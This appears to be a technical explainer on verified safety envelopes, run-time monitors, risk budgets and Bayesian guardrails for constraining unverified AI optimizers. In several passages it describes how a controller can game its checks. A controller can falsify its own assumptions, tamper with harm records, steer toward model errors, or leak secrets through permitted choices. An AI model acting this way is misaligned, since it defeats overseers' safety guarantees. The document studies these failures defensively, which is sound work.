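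The procedure never removes more states than necessary. If a controller can stay inside a set of acceptable states forever, each state in that set has an action that leads only to states in the set, so no round can be the first to remove one of them. The final set therefore contains every such set. *Permissive strategies*, by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, proves the corresponding result for games in which one player must avoid bad positions. In these games, the strategy "stay in the winning set" permits everything that any winning strategy permits.

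The largest envelope combines different safe plans without letting the optimizer mix them dangerously. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if it alternated between the two plans every tenth of a second, it would drive straight into the obstacle. At first the envelope permits steering either way. Once the car is so far left that only the left-hand route is safe, the envelope no longer permits steering right.

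Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed this idea in the 1980s for factories, communication networks and other systems that change through separate events. Their 1989 paper, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. A supervisor lists the events that may happen next but does not choose among them, so it is a safety envelope. Ramadge and Wonham call a set of event sequences controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. The union of controllable sets is controllable, so any specification contains a largest controllable set, and the supervisor that enforces it is "minimally restrictive".

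Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate one-way doors for each animal. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must never let the animals share a room and must always leave them a way back to their starting rooms. In the least restrictive solution, the supervisor needs to remember only one fact at a time. While both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and opens to the mouse only the rooms from which it can return.

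Wonham and Ramadge give the repeated-removal procedure for such systems in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*. If the model of the system has *m* states and the model of the specification has *n*, the procedure finishes within *mn* rounds. The difficulty is that *m* can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system.

### Why liveness has no largest envelope

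Suppose the tank's owner also requires that the tank, which starts empty, eventually holds at least five litres. One rule that guarantees this gives the optimizer ten minutes to do anything that cannot cause an overflow, after which it must add water until the tank is half full. A rule with eleven free minutes also works and permits more, as does one with twelve, and so on. An envelope that permitted everything these rules permit would always have to allow another minute of waiting. The optimizer could then wait forever and, in dry weather, leave the tank empty.

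Bernet and colleagues generalize this argument, proving that if a game has a largest winning strategy, then it is essentially a safety game, and the strategy is to stay in the winning set. Their proof considers an infinite path that stays among winning positions but still loses. A player can follow this path for any finite stretch and still win by then switching to a winning strategy, so a largest winning strategy would have to permit every finite stretch. It would then also permit the whole path, which loses. This cannot happen with a safety property, because an execution that violates one does so irreversibly after finitely many steps. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, note the same division in supervisory control, where a unique largest solution exists for processes that terminate but generally not for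 those that run forever.

The cat-and-mouse problem has a largest solution even though the supervisor must let the animals return home. The supervisor only has to ensure that a way back always exists, and the animals never have to take it.

Designers can recover a largest envelope by setting a deadline, which turns liveness into safety. If the tank must be half full within an hour, even an empty tank needs only three minutes of pumping at two litres a minute, so the envelope lets the optimizer wait for the first 57 minutes. Bernet and colleagues similarly count visits to certain positions and cap the count, which lets them construct an envelope that covers every winning strategy that depends only on the current position.

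### Computing envelopes for continuous motion

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no procedure can go through its states one at a time. For such systems, *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) computes envelopes as formulas. Engineers specify the system's possible actions, the differential equations for its motion, the longest time between decisions and the safety condition. The algorithm then finds the invariant and the condition under which each action is permitted.

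Their running example is a train that must not pass the point up to which the network has cleared it to travel. The train can accelerate at *A* or brake at *B*, it decides at least every *T* seconds, and its speed is *v*. The algorithm finds the invariant *d* > *v*²/2*B*, where *d* is the remaining distance, and permits acceleration when

*d* > *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B*.

With *v* = 20, *A* = 2, *B* = 5 and *T* = 0.1, this gives the 42.81 metres of the car example. Because the answer is a formula, it covers every train that fits the sketch. Kabra and colleagues contrast this with numerical methods, which divide the state space into cells and must treat each extra parameter as another dimension.

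The algorithm starts from a game in which one player picks the actions and the other makes the environment's choices. The first player wins if the system stays safe forever. The largest invariant is the set of states from which the first player can win, but it is hard to compute because the game never ends. The algorithm therefore restricts the first player to strategies that are easier to analyse. This can only shrink the set of winning states, so the result remains safe. In the simplest version, the player picks one action and repeats it forever. For the train, this restriction removes no winning states, because if constant braking cannot stop the train in time, nothing else can.

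Other systems need a sequence of different actions. One benchmark is a robot that can move only left or down, at a fixed speed, in a corridor with a corner. It can go down forever in the vertical part, but in the horizontal part it has to go left and then turn down at the right moment. When the algorithm allows one switch of action, it adds the controllable part of the horizontal section, provided the robot can't travel more than the corridor's width between decisions. Allowing more switches adds nothing further.

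Once the algorithm has an invariant, it permits any action that is certain to keep the invariant true until the next decision. Kabra and colleagues also give a test of whether an envelope is the largest possible. The test checks whether the environment has a winning strategy from every state that the envelope excludes. They ran the algorithm on eight problems, using a laptop.

| Benchmark | Time to compute the envelope (s) | Time to check its proof (s) | Shown to be the largest? | Needs switches of action? |
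|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Sled | 20 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Intersection | 49 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Parachute | 46 | 8 | No | No |
| Curvebot | 26 | 9 | No | No |
| Coolant | 49 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Corridor | 20 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Power station | 26 | 17 | Yes | Yes |

A separate theorem prover, KeYmaera X, proved all eight envelopes safe, so nobody has to trust the algorithm that found them. The method could not exactly solve the differential equations for the parachute and the Curvebot, so it used approximations and did not establish that those two envelopes were the largest possible. Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand.

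These are small problems, and the running time rises steeply with size. The algorithm repeatedly eliminates variables from formulas about real numbers, which can take doubly exponential time. One benchmark took 26 seconds with simplification at intermediate steps and did not finish in 20 minutes without it.

### Checking a recovery plan at each step

When a system is too complicated for a formula, engineers can use a monitor to check at run time whether an action leaves a way to recover. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches from an unverified controller to a verified backup before recovery becomes impossible. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, verify each of the backup controller's plans instead of the controller itself.

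At each step the system does the following:

1. The optimizer proposes an action.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan, a finite sequence of actions that begins with the optimizer's action and then brings the system to safety.
3. A decision module checks whether the plan is permanently safe. It must keep the system in acceptable states under every disturbance in the model, even if the system repeats the plan's last action forever.
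4. If the plan passes, it replaces the plan in storage. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan and deletes it, unless it is the only action left.

The invariant is that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. It holds at the start because the designers supply an initial safe plan. Suppose it holds at some step. The stored plan is then either the old one, which is safe by assumption, or a new one that has passed the check. Its first action leads to an acceptable state, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there. The invariant therefore holds at the next step, and by induction the system is safe at every step, whatever either controller proposes.

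The stored plan serves the same purpose as assumption 4, since it always provides an acceptable action. The trusted base consists of the decision module, the world model and the initial plan. For the car, the backup's plan might be to carry out the optimizer's action for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. At 20 m/s, the check accepts such a plan with acceleration as the first action if and only if the gap is more than 42.81 metres, so it enforces the largest envelope without anyone having to derive the formula.

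Other systems may permit fewer actions than the largest envelope allows. If the backup controller fails to find a safe plan, the system overrides the optimizer even when such a plan exists. A stored plan is also a fixed sequence that cannot respond to disturbances, so the range of possible future states widens as the check extends further ahead. A decision module that rejected everything would satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the optimizer always keeps control. The optimizer must propose only actions from which recovery is possible, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

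They tested the architecture in simulation on groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, the networks on their own let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module enforcing a minimum of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with fifteen aircraft, which had 240 state variables in total, no two came closer than 1,500.5 feet.

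With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the new architecture kept them 1,600 feet apart. The decision module intervened less and let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes. An optimizer with this freedom may use up nearly all of the safety distance, so the designers have to allow for errors in the model when they set that distance. These tests could not reveal such errors because the decision module and the simulation used the same model of the aircraft's motion.

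Speed is another practical limit. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions. A longer plan would need parallel or faster computing. A late check doesn't endanger the aircraft, because they follow the stored plan, but the optimizer then no longer controls them.

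### Several components with their own envelopes

Large systems have too many joint states to compute a single envelope. Ten tanks with eleven levels each have 11¹⁰ joint states, about 26 billion. Engineers prefer to prove each component safe separately and combine the proofs.

Intersecting two envelopes for the same component may leave it with no permitted action. Suppose one envelope keeps a tank from ever exceeding ten litres and another keeps it from ever falling below ten. At ten litres the first permits only draining and the second forbids only draining, so together they permit nothing, even though each satisfies assumption 4. Ramadge and Wonham describe the same problem for supervisors. Two supervisors that each allow a system to complete its tasks can block it when they work together. Ramadge and Wonham prove that this does not happen if the two sets of completed tasks are compatible,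 meaning that any opening sequence of events that both sets allow can be continued to a completed task that both allow.

When the components are separate but affect one another, engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove each component safe on an assumption about its inputs, and they also prove a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a paper funded by ARIA, give a general mathematical account. In its simplest form, a component has a state *s*, an output *v*(*s*) that depends only on the state, and a rule *u*(*s*, *i*) that gives the next state after input *i*. Let φ be the condition that makes a state safe, α the assumption about inputs and γ the guarantee about outputs. The component's certificate consists of two implications:

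- If φ(*s*) and α(*i*) hold, then φ(*u*(*s*, *i*)) holds.
- If φ(*s*) holds, then γ(*v*(*s*)) holds.

The engineers then check that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption and whatever the whole system guarantees to the outside. Capucci and Myers prove that if both implications hold, the combined system has a certificate of the same form, so nobody has to redo the components' own proofs.

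In another example, two covered tanks have separate controllers and optimizers, and everything that leaves one tank flows into the other. Each can drain at most one litre a minute. The envelope from the rain example, *h* + *a* + 1 ≤ 10, keeps each tank safe if at most one litre a minute arrives from the other. Each tank is guaranteed to send out no more than that, but only while it isn't overflowing, since an overflow would also spill into the other tank.

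The proof avoids circularity by using induction over time, even though each tank's safety depends on the other's. If neither tank is overflowing now, neither sends out more than a litre in the next minute. Both assumptions therefore hold for that minute, and neither tank is overflowing when it ends. This step works because each output depends on the present state and not on the input arriving at the same moment. If each tank's output depended instantly on the other's, neither assumption could be established without first assuming the other.

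If one owner installs a two-litre drain, both tanks' certificates for their own safety remain correct, but the guarantee no longer implies the neighbour's assumption, so the combined proof fails. An owner can safely replace a component with any other that assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines refinement between contracts in essentially this way. Capucci and Myers extend their account to systems with random transitions and to differential equations, but they focus on the mathematics and leave practical tools for later work.

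Assumptions about uncertified parts of the world carry a further risk. A controller that only has to satisfy "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" can succeed by making the assumption false. Majumdar and Schmuck warn that a controller may "cheat" in this way. For example, a self-driving car required to avoid collisions as long as other drivers stay in their lanes could meet the requirement by forcing someone out of a lane. Supervisory control rules out such solutions by requiring that the surroundings always remain able to satisfy the assumption.

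Some components have a safe envelope only if certain behaviour from their neighbours is guaranteed. In a line of cars, for example, no car can prevent the one behind from running into it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) handles the cars in order, so that each car's envelope can rely on a guarantee about the car behind. This works when the dependencies between components run in one direction.

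Dividing a joint envelope among components can also reduce their freedom. Suppose two cars wait at a junction that only one can cross at a time. The largest joint envelope permits either car to go while the other waits, or both to wait. If designers let each car take any action that the joint envelope ever permits it, both could go at once and collide. Separate envelopes are safe only if at least one car has to wait. The designers can give priority to either car, but neither arrangement includes the other, so there is no largest pair of separate envelopes, even though avoiding a collision is a safety property. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes certifying several such divisions in advance and letting the learning process choose among them.

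## Proofs with probabilities and uncertain world models

The theorem about permitted actions rules out failure in every case the world model allows. Few real systems can meet that standard, because pumps break and drivers swerve, and a model that includes every such event may leave no actions in the envelope. Designers can instead limit the probability of harm. The optimizer can then take actions that go wrong only in unlikely cases, but whether it can safely take a small risk now depends on the risks it takes at other times.

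### A limit on the probability of harm

In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the first version of the gatekeeper plan, Dalrymple gave an example of such a limit in symbols. With slightly simpler notation, it is:

𝔼_ω∼Ω [ ∃*v*: Harmed(*v*, World(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*, World(nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one possible outcome of everything the model leaves to chance, such as the weather and equipment failures, and Ω is the probability distribution over these outcomes. World(AI, ω) is the history that follows if the AI controls the system, and World(nothing, ω) is the history if it does nothing. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over ω, which for a yes-or-no statement is the probability that it is true. In words, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

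Both histories use the same ω, so if a storm would flood a house whatever the controller did, the flood does not count. The formula does not offset harms against benefits, so if the controller releases water that floods one house and saves ten, the one flood counts in full. The formula also treats one victim and a thousand alike. It requires a sensible definition of "nothing" as well. If doing nothing in a moving car means crashing, a controller could injure the same passengers in some other way without breaking the limit. In a revised thesis, Dalrymple pointed to research on measuring degrees of harm and regret, which could address some of these problems. Nora Ammann's 2026 rewrite of Dalrymple's thesis kept the comparison with doing nothing.

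### How small risks add up

Dalrymple's limit applies to a whole history, whereas a run-time checker approves one action at a time. The braking car makes ten decisions a second, or 10,000 in less than 17 minutes. If each decision carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk over those 10,000 decisions to 1 in 10,000, the car could take a risk of only about 1 in 100 million at each decision.

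The total risk reaches 63 per cent if the optimizer uses its full allowance at every step. An optimizer that seldom takes risks would stay far below that, but the guarantee cannot rely on this, because nobody has verified how the optimizer chooses. The 63 per cent maximum holds even if the risks are not independent, as long as the limit applies to the risk at each step given everything that has happened so far.

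The same problem affects the inductive proofs for run-time checkers. In a footnote to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple requires only that the backup controller is still "very likely" to be able to recover after each action, and notes that induction can certify such a system. But the guarantee then weakens slightly with each step, and the proof has to include the total loss.

### Spending a risk budget

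Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of rain on the water tank each minute, regardless of what happened earlier. The owner accepts a 1 per cent chance of an overflow in a 1,000-minute run. A pump setting is a gamble if the tank will overflow when it rains but not otherwise. For example, doing nothing when the tank holds ten litres is a gamble. The original specification forbade all gambles.

A limit of 0.1 per cent on the risk of each action permits a gamble every minute, which again gives a total risk of 63 per cent. Dividing the 1 per cent equally among the minutes gives a limit of 0.001 per cent, which permits no gambles and leaves the owner's whole allowance unused. A risk budget avoids both problems by counting only the risks the optimizer takes. The optimizer can gamble in any ten of the minutes, with a total risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, just under 1 per cent, and after the tenth gamble the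 original envelope applies.

Engineers could also verify a complete policy by calculating its chance of an overflow over the whole run. This allows policies that a fixed limit of ten gambles rules out. For example, if electricity is cheap on half of all days, a policy could gamble twenty times on cheap days and never on others. Its total risk is half of 1 − 0.999²⁰, which is also just under 1 per cent. But the optimizer has to commit to the policy before the run begins.

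Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two by letting the budget depend on events. Their shield stores a number *y*, the probability of a violation that the optimizer may still cause. When the optimizer proposes an action, it also assigns a budget *v*(*s*′) to each state *s*′ that might come next. The shield permits the action if

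expected value of *v*(*s*′) ≤ *y*.

Each budget *v*(*s*′) must be at least the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from *s*′, and the budget is 1 in any state where the violation has already happened. In the tank example, an optimizer that starts with a budget of 1 per cent before it learns the price of electricity can assign 2 per cent to a day when electricity is cheap and nothing to a day when it is expensive.

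The safety proof is short. The expected budget never rises, and the budget is 1 after a violation and never below 0 otherwise, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the starting budget. The remaining budget always covers the lowest achievable risk, and this invariant ensures that the optimizer always has a permitted choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse under mild assumptions. If the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risks, then for every policy that meets the bound, it permits one that achieves as much reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had proved similar results for a single known model.

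| Method | What the optimizer may do with the tank | Highest chance of an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.1 per cent on each action | Gamble every minute | 63 per cent |
| Limit of 0.001 per cent on each action | Never gamble | 0 |
| Budget with a fixed charge for each gamble | Gamble in any ten minutes, chosen during the run | Just under 1 per cent |
| Verification of a complete policy | Follow any policy that meets the bound, chosen before the run | 1 per cent |
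| Budget that depends on events | Follow any policy that meets the bound, chosen during the run | 1 per cent |

In the tank, a gamble either causes an overflow within the minute or does no damage. Other risky actions cause trouble later, and the budget has to cover that too. In *RECREG* (2026), the optimizer may act at step *t* only if, with a backup policy in control from then on, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state would be at most an allowance ε_*t*. The paper's theorem is that the whole run stays within a total risk ε if the allowances add up to at most ε and the backup alone would also stay within ε from the start. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. A run with no fixed end needs allowances that shrink, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8. By the twentieth step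 of that sequence, the allowance is about a millionth of ε, so the optimizer has little freedom left.

Designers can budget quantities other than the probability of failure. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets each step's cost limit from the remaining budget. The total cost stays within the budget if the limits add up to no more than the budget and a fallback action within the limit always exists. *ProSh* (2025) budgets the expected discounted cost, which gives a weaker guarantee over a long run because later costs count for less. If each step reduces the weight by 1 per cent, an accident at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start.

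### Sets of probability distributions

The risk calculations for the tank assume that the owner knows the exact probability of rain, whereas the original example gave the rain no probability. The definition of guaranteed safe AI uses a set of probability distributions to combine chance with Knightian uncertainty, and a policy has to meet its bound under every distribution in the set. Such a set can represent both cases and any degree of uncertainty between them.

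Suppose the owner knows only that the probability of rain in any minute lies between zero and some maximum and may vary from minute to minute. More rain is always worse for this tank, so the owner only needs to check a policy at the maximum probability. The bound for the whole run is still 1 per cent.

| Highest probability of rain in a minute | Gambles permitted in a run | Chance of an overflow at that probability |
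|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 0.996 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 5 | 0.996 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 2 | 0.998 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 1 per cent |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 |

Widening the set can only shrink the envelope, because the policy must also pass under each added distribution. In the last row, the envelope is the same as when the rain had no probability.

Requiring a plan to meet the specification under every possibility in a set is also stricter than averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the tank has to empty through either an eastern or a western pipe. One is cracked, nobody knows which, and using the cracked one has a 2 per cent chance of flooding a house. The specification allows a 1 per cent chance. An engineer who gives the two possibilities equal weight calculates a 1 per cent risk for each pipe and approves both. If the world model is an unweighted set,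 neither pipe passes, because each exceeds the limit in the case where it is the cracked one.

A controller that tosses a coin to choose the pipe passes, since its risk is 1 per cent whichever pipe is cracked. This assumes the crack is there before the coin lands. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a more demanding test, in which an adversary picks the worst distribution separately for each action. The adversary can crack whichever pipe the coin selects, so the risk is 2 per cent and the controller fails.

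davidad planned to build the Open Agency Architecture's world model from convex sets of distributions, which also contain every weighted average of their members. Adding the averages does not exclude any further policies, because a policy's risk under an average of two models is the average of its two risks and never exceeds the larger one. The harder problem is choosing how wide to make the set. One commenter on the post described the hope as a balance. The set has to retain enough probability that workable policies exist, but include enough possibilities that any harmful plan fails under at least one of them. The commenter thought that if this works, somebody should be able to show it in a very small example, and reported that davidad agreed and intended to produce one.

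Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use data to determine the width of the set. They sample each action many times and calculate, for each possible next state, an interval that contains its true probability at a chosen confidence level. With few samples, the intervals are wide, and sometimes no policy passes the safety check. More samples narrow the intervals, which gives the optimizer more policies to choose from.

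Showing that a risk is very small takes an enormous number of samples. Under the formula used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *N* independent trials without a failure show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure is below about 3.7/*N*. To show that a decision by the car carries a risk below 1 in 100 million, engineers would need about 370 million trials without a crash. Samples also cannot prove that an event nobody has observed is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

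The confidence level also limits the guarantee. In their experiments, it is 95 per cent for the whole set, so there is up to a 5 per cent chance that the set does not contain the true model. That would be 500 times the risk that a specification like Dalrymple's permits.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how errors in the world model weaken a proof. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

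(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the probability of completing 10,000 steps without an error is only about 37 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require an error probability of about one in a million per step.

The estimate is cautious in that it counts every error as a failure, although many are harmless. But it assumes the proof shows that the policy certainly meets the specification according to the model. If the proof only bounds the probability of a violation, engineers have to add that risk. The estimate also assumes that ε is the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right until then. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at that step, the errors could fall at different steps in different runs, and the guarantee is then only 1 − *n*ε, which is zero in the first example.

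The value of ε must also hold in the situations that this policy brings about. Tests in ordinary traffic do not establish this for an optimizer that steers toward the rare situations where the model is wrong. Engineers cannot derive ε from the model itself, so they need outside evidence for it.

### Cautious but plausible theories

A learning system could weigh many world models against the evidence instead of relying on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that does this. It starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities on the data using Bayes' rule. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these harm probabilities can underestimate the risk if the true theory is one of the less probable ones. Taking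 the maximum avoids this if the true theory is on the list, but almost any action is dangerous according to some theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that give a high probability of harm but are still plausible given the data.

The first theorem covers data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. After enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as large and is therefore an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so an engineer would not know when the bound starts to hold.

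An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent draws. In this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

For example, suppose that four theories have posteriors of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent, and that the risk of an action under them is 0.1, 0.5, 4 and 30 per cent respectively.

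| α | Theories kept | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The top two | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.05 | The top three | 4 per cent |
| 0.01 | All four | 30 per cent |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 1.1 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, a guardrail that uses the average rejects the action, but the cautious guardrail with α = 0.1 accepts it. A lower α makes the guardrail more cautious. By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct for every action at every time.

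The proof bounds how far the posterior of the true theory is likely to fall. When that theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior does not rise on average, so the chance that the inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The posterior therefore stays above δ times its starting value with probability at least 1 − δ. Since this bound is more than α, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step with at least the same probability.

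δ does not grow with the number of steps, unlike the loss in the (1 − ε)ⁿ estimate. But the guardrail limits risk per action, so if it allows a risk of up to *C* on each of *n* actions, the bound for the whole run is δ + *nC*.

The proof rests on demanding assumptions, including that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and that the system calculates the posteriors exactly. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 5 per cent, α has to be less than 1 in 20 million. The guardrail then has to account for theories that the data have almost refuted, so it may forbid nearly everything.

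While the recording system works, a theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm also fit the data equally well. But with a low enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average payout of each arm, which gives 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 plays, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

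Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 per cent per play, because 25 plays at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was near zero, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. An episode ended whenever a guardrail rejected all ten arms. When α was near one, the cautious guardrail seldom intervened, and explosions were frequent. At middle values, it performed about as well as the simple average over theories, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore gives little practical reason to prefer the cautious bound to the average, except when α is so low that the optimizer has almost no actions to choose from.

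Real posteriors are too complex to calculate exactly, so the Scientist AI guardrail of 2025 would estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues suggest the guardrail could also refuse questions with an almost impossible premise, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

A network might also underestimate harm systematically because it has acquired a goal of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound the chance that training produces such a network. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the risk of harm by more than a set amount. Their theorem is

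probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, they group the possible predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

The theorem is simple, and its value depends on the claim that both factors are small, which Bengio and colleagues support by argument. They expect *R* to be small because a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, which random predictors almost never produce. They expect *C* to be small because the training would never reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

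Another difference is that the 2024 bounds limit the risk of harm under the true theory, while the 2026 theorem measures harm by the exact posterior, the best estimate that the available data support. If the data do not reveal a hazard, a perfect predictor would miss it, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

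The guardrail in this design compares acting with abstaining, much as Dalrymple's formula compares acting with doing nothing. But the guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 is as large as a rise from 10 to about 18 per cent. A fixed threshold therefore lets the system add much more risk when the situation is already dangerous.

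## Properties that free choice can destroy

An optimizer inside a verified envelope keeps the invariant true or the risk within its bound. Other properties of the envelope as a whole may not hold for the system inside it. Even with a perfect world model, a system that takes only permitted actions may do nothing useful, reveal a secret or treat two groups of people differently.

### Usefulness and progress

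The braking envelope always permits braking, so a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same problem in software gates that approve or block each of an AI agent's actions. A gate can meet a certified limit on missed violations by blocking every action. Owners who want a minimum level of performance have to specify it separately.

A gate that checks single actions cannot enforce every such requirement. Ray proves that a gate can enforce only safety properties if it must decide before each irreversible action and never interfere with a run that complies. Suppose the policy is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Once the gate allows a payment, the agent can put off the confirmation forever, but blocking the payment may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it.

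Progress also fails when the optimizer always takes the same permitted branch. For example, a traffic controller may give a green light each minute to the north road or the east road, but not both. Both roads have long queues, and 20 cars a minute can cross from the north but only 15 from the east. An optimizer that maximizes the number of crossings always picks the north road, so drivers on the east road wait forever. Proofs of progress for concurrent programs often assume a fair scheduler, one that eventually picks any option that keeps coming up, but the envelope does not make the optimizer fair.

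If the specification requires that every driver eventually crosses, any true refinement must meet that requirement, but enforcing it one action at a time is difficult. As with the half-full tank, a deadline solves this. If the east road must get a green light at least once every three minutes, the optimizer can get 55 cars across in that time instead of 60, a loss of about 8 per cent.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) enforces liveness without a deadline. Its shield takes a policy that assigns a probability to each action and raises the probabilities of actions that lead towards a required goal. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly it does this. The paper proves that a weak enough setting brings the expected reward as close as desired to what the policy would earn without the shield, provided the system can get from any state in which the goal is achievable to any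 other such state. But the parameter also determines how often the system visits the goal, so a setting that barely reduces the reward can mean a very long wait.

### Secrets in permitted choices

Secrecy can fail even when the specification seems to guarantee it. Suppose a program may set a visible variable to any value. An observer then learns nothing from its output about a secret stored elsewhere in the computer. But a program that sets the variable to the secret is still a valid refinement, because the secret is one of the permitted values. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan credits this example, known as the refinement paradox, to a 1988 paper by Jacob.

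*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows how a malicious developer could exploit the freedom a specification leaves. Its example is a login manager that must be able to list every existing account once, in any order. The developer's version sorts the list forwards if the administrator's password comes before a certain guess, and backwards otherwise. The developer can still prove that the program meets its specification, because both orders are allowed. An attacker who controls the guess can halve the range of possible passwords with each call, so 20 calls are enough to find one password among a million. With ten accounts, a cleverer version could reveal the password in one call, because ten names have 3,628,800 possible orders.

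Researchers disagree about whether such a specification was ever secure. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, quote Bill Roscoe's view that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave insecurely. They therefore measure leakage by assuming the worst permitted implementation. Others call the specification secure because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Roscoe's view is safer for a system with an unverified optimizer, since nothing excludes the worst implementation.

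McIver and Morgan also deny that there is a paradox. Ordinary refinement was never meant to preserve every desirable property of a program, and it does not preserve speed either. Jaeger and Hardin explain that refinement constrains a program's result, whereas confidentiality constrains how the program produces it.

### Requirements on sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider build on work by John McLean to give a general account of which requirements refinement preserves. A system whose set of executions is *T* has an ordinary property *P* if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of executions, so it lists acceptable systems instead of acceptable executions. The system satisfies **H** if *T* ∈ **H**.

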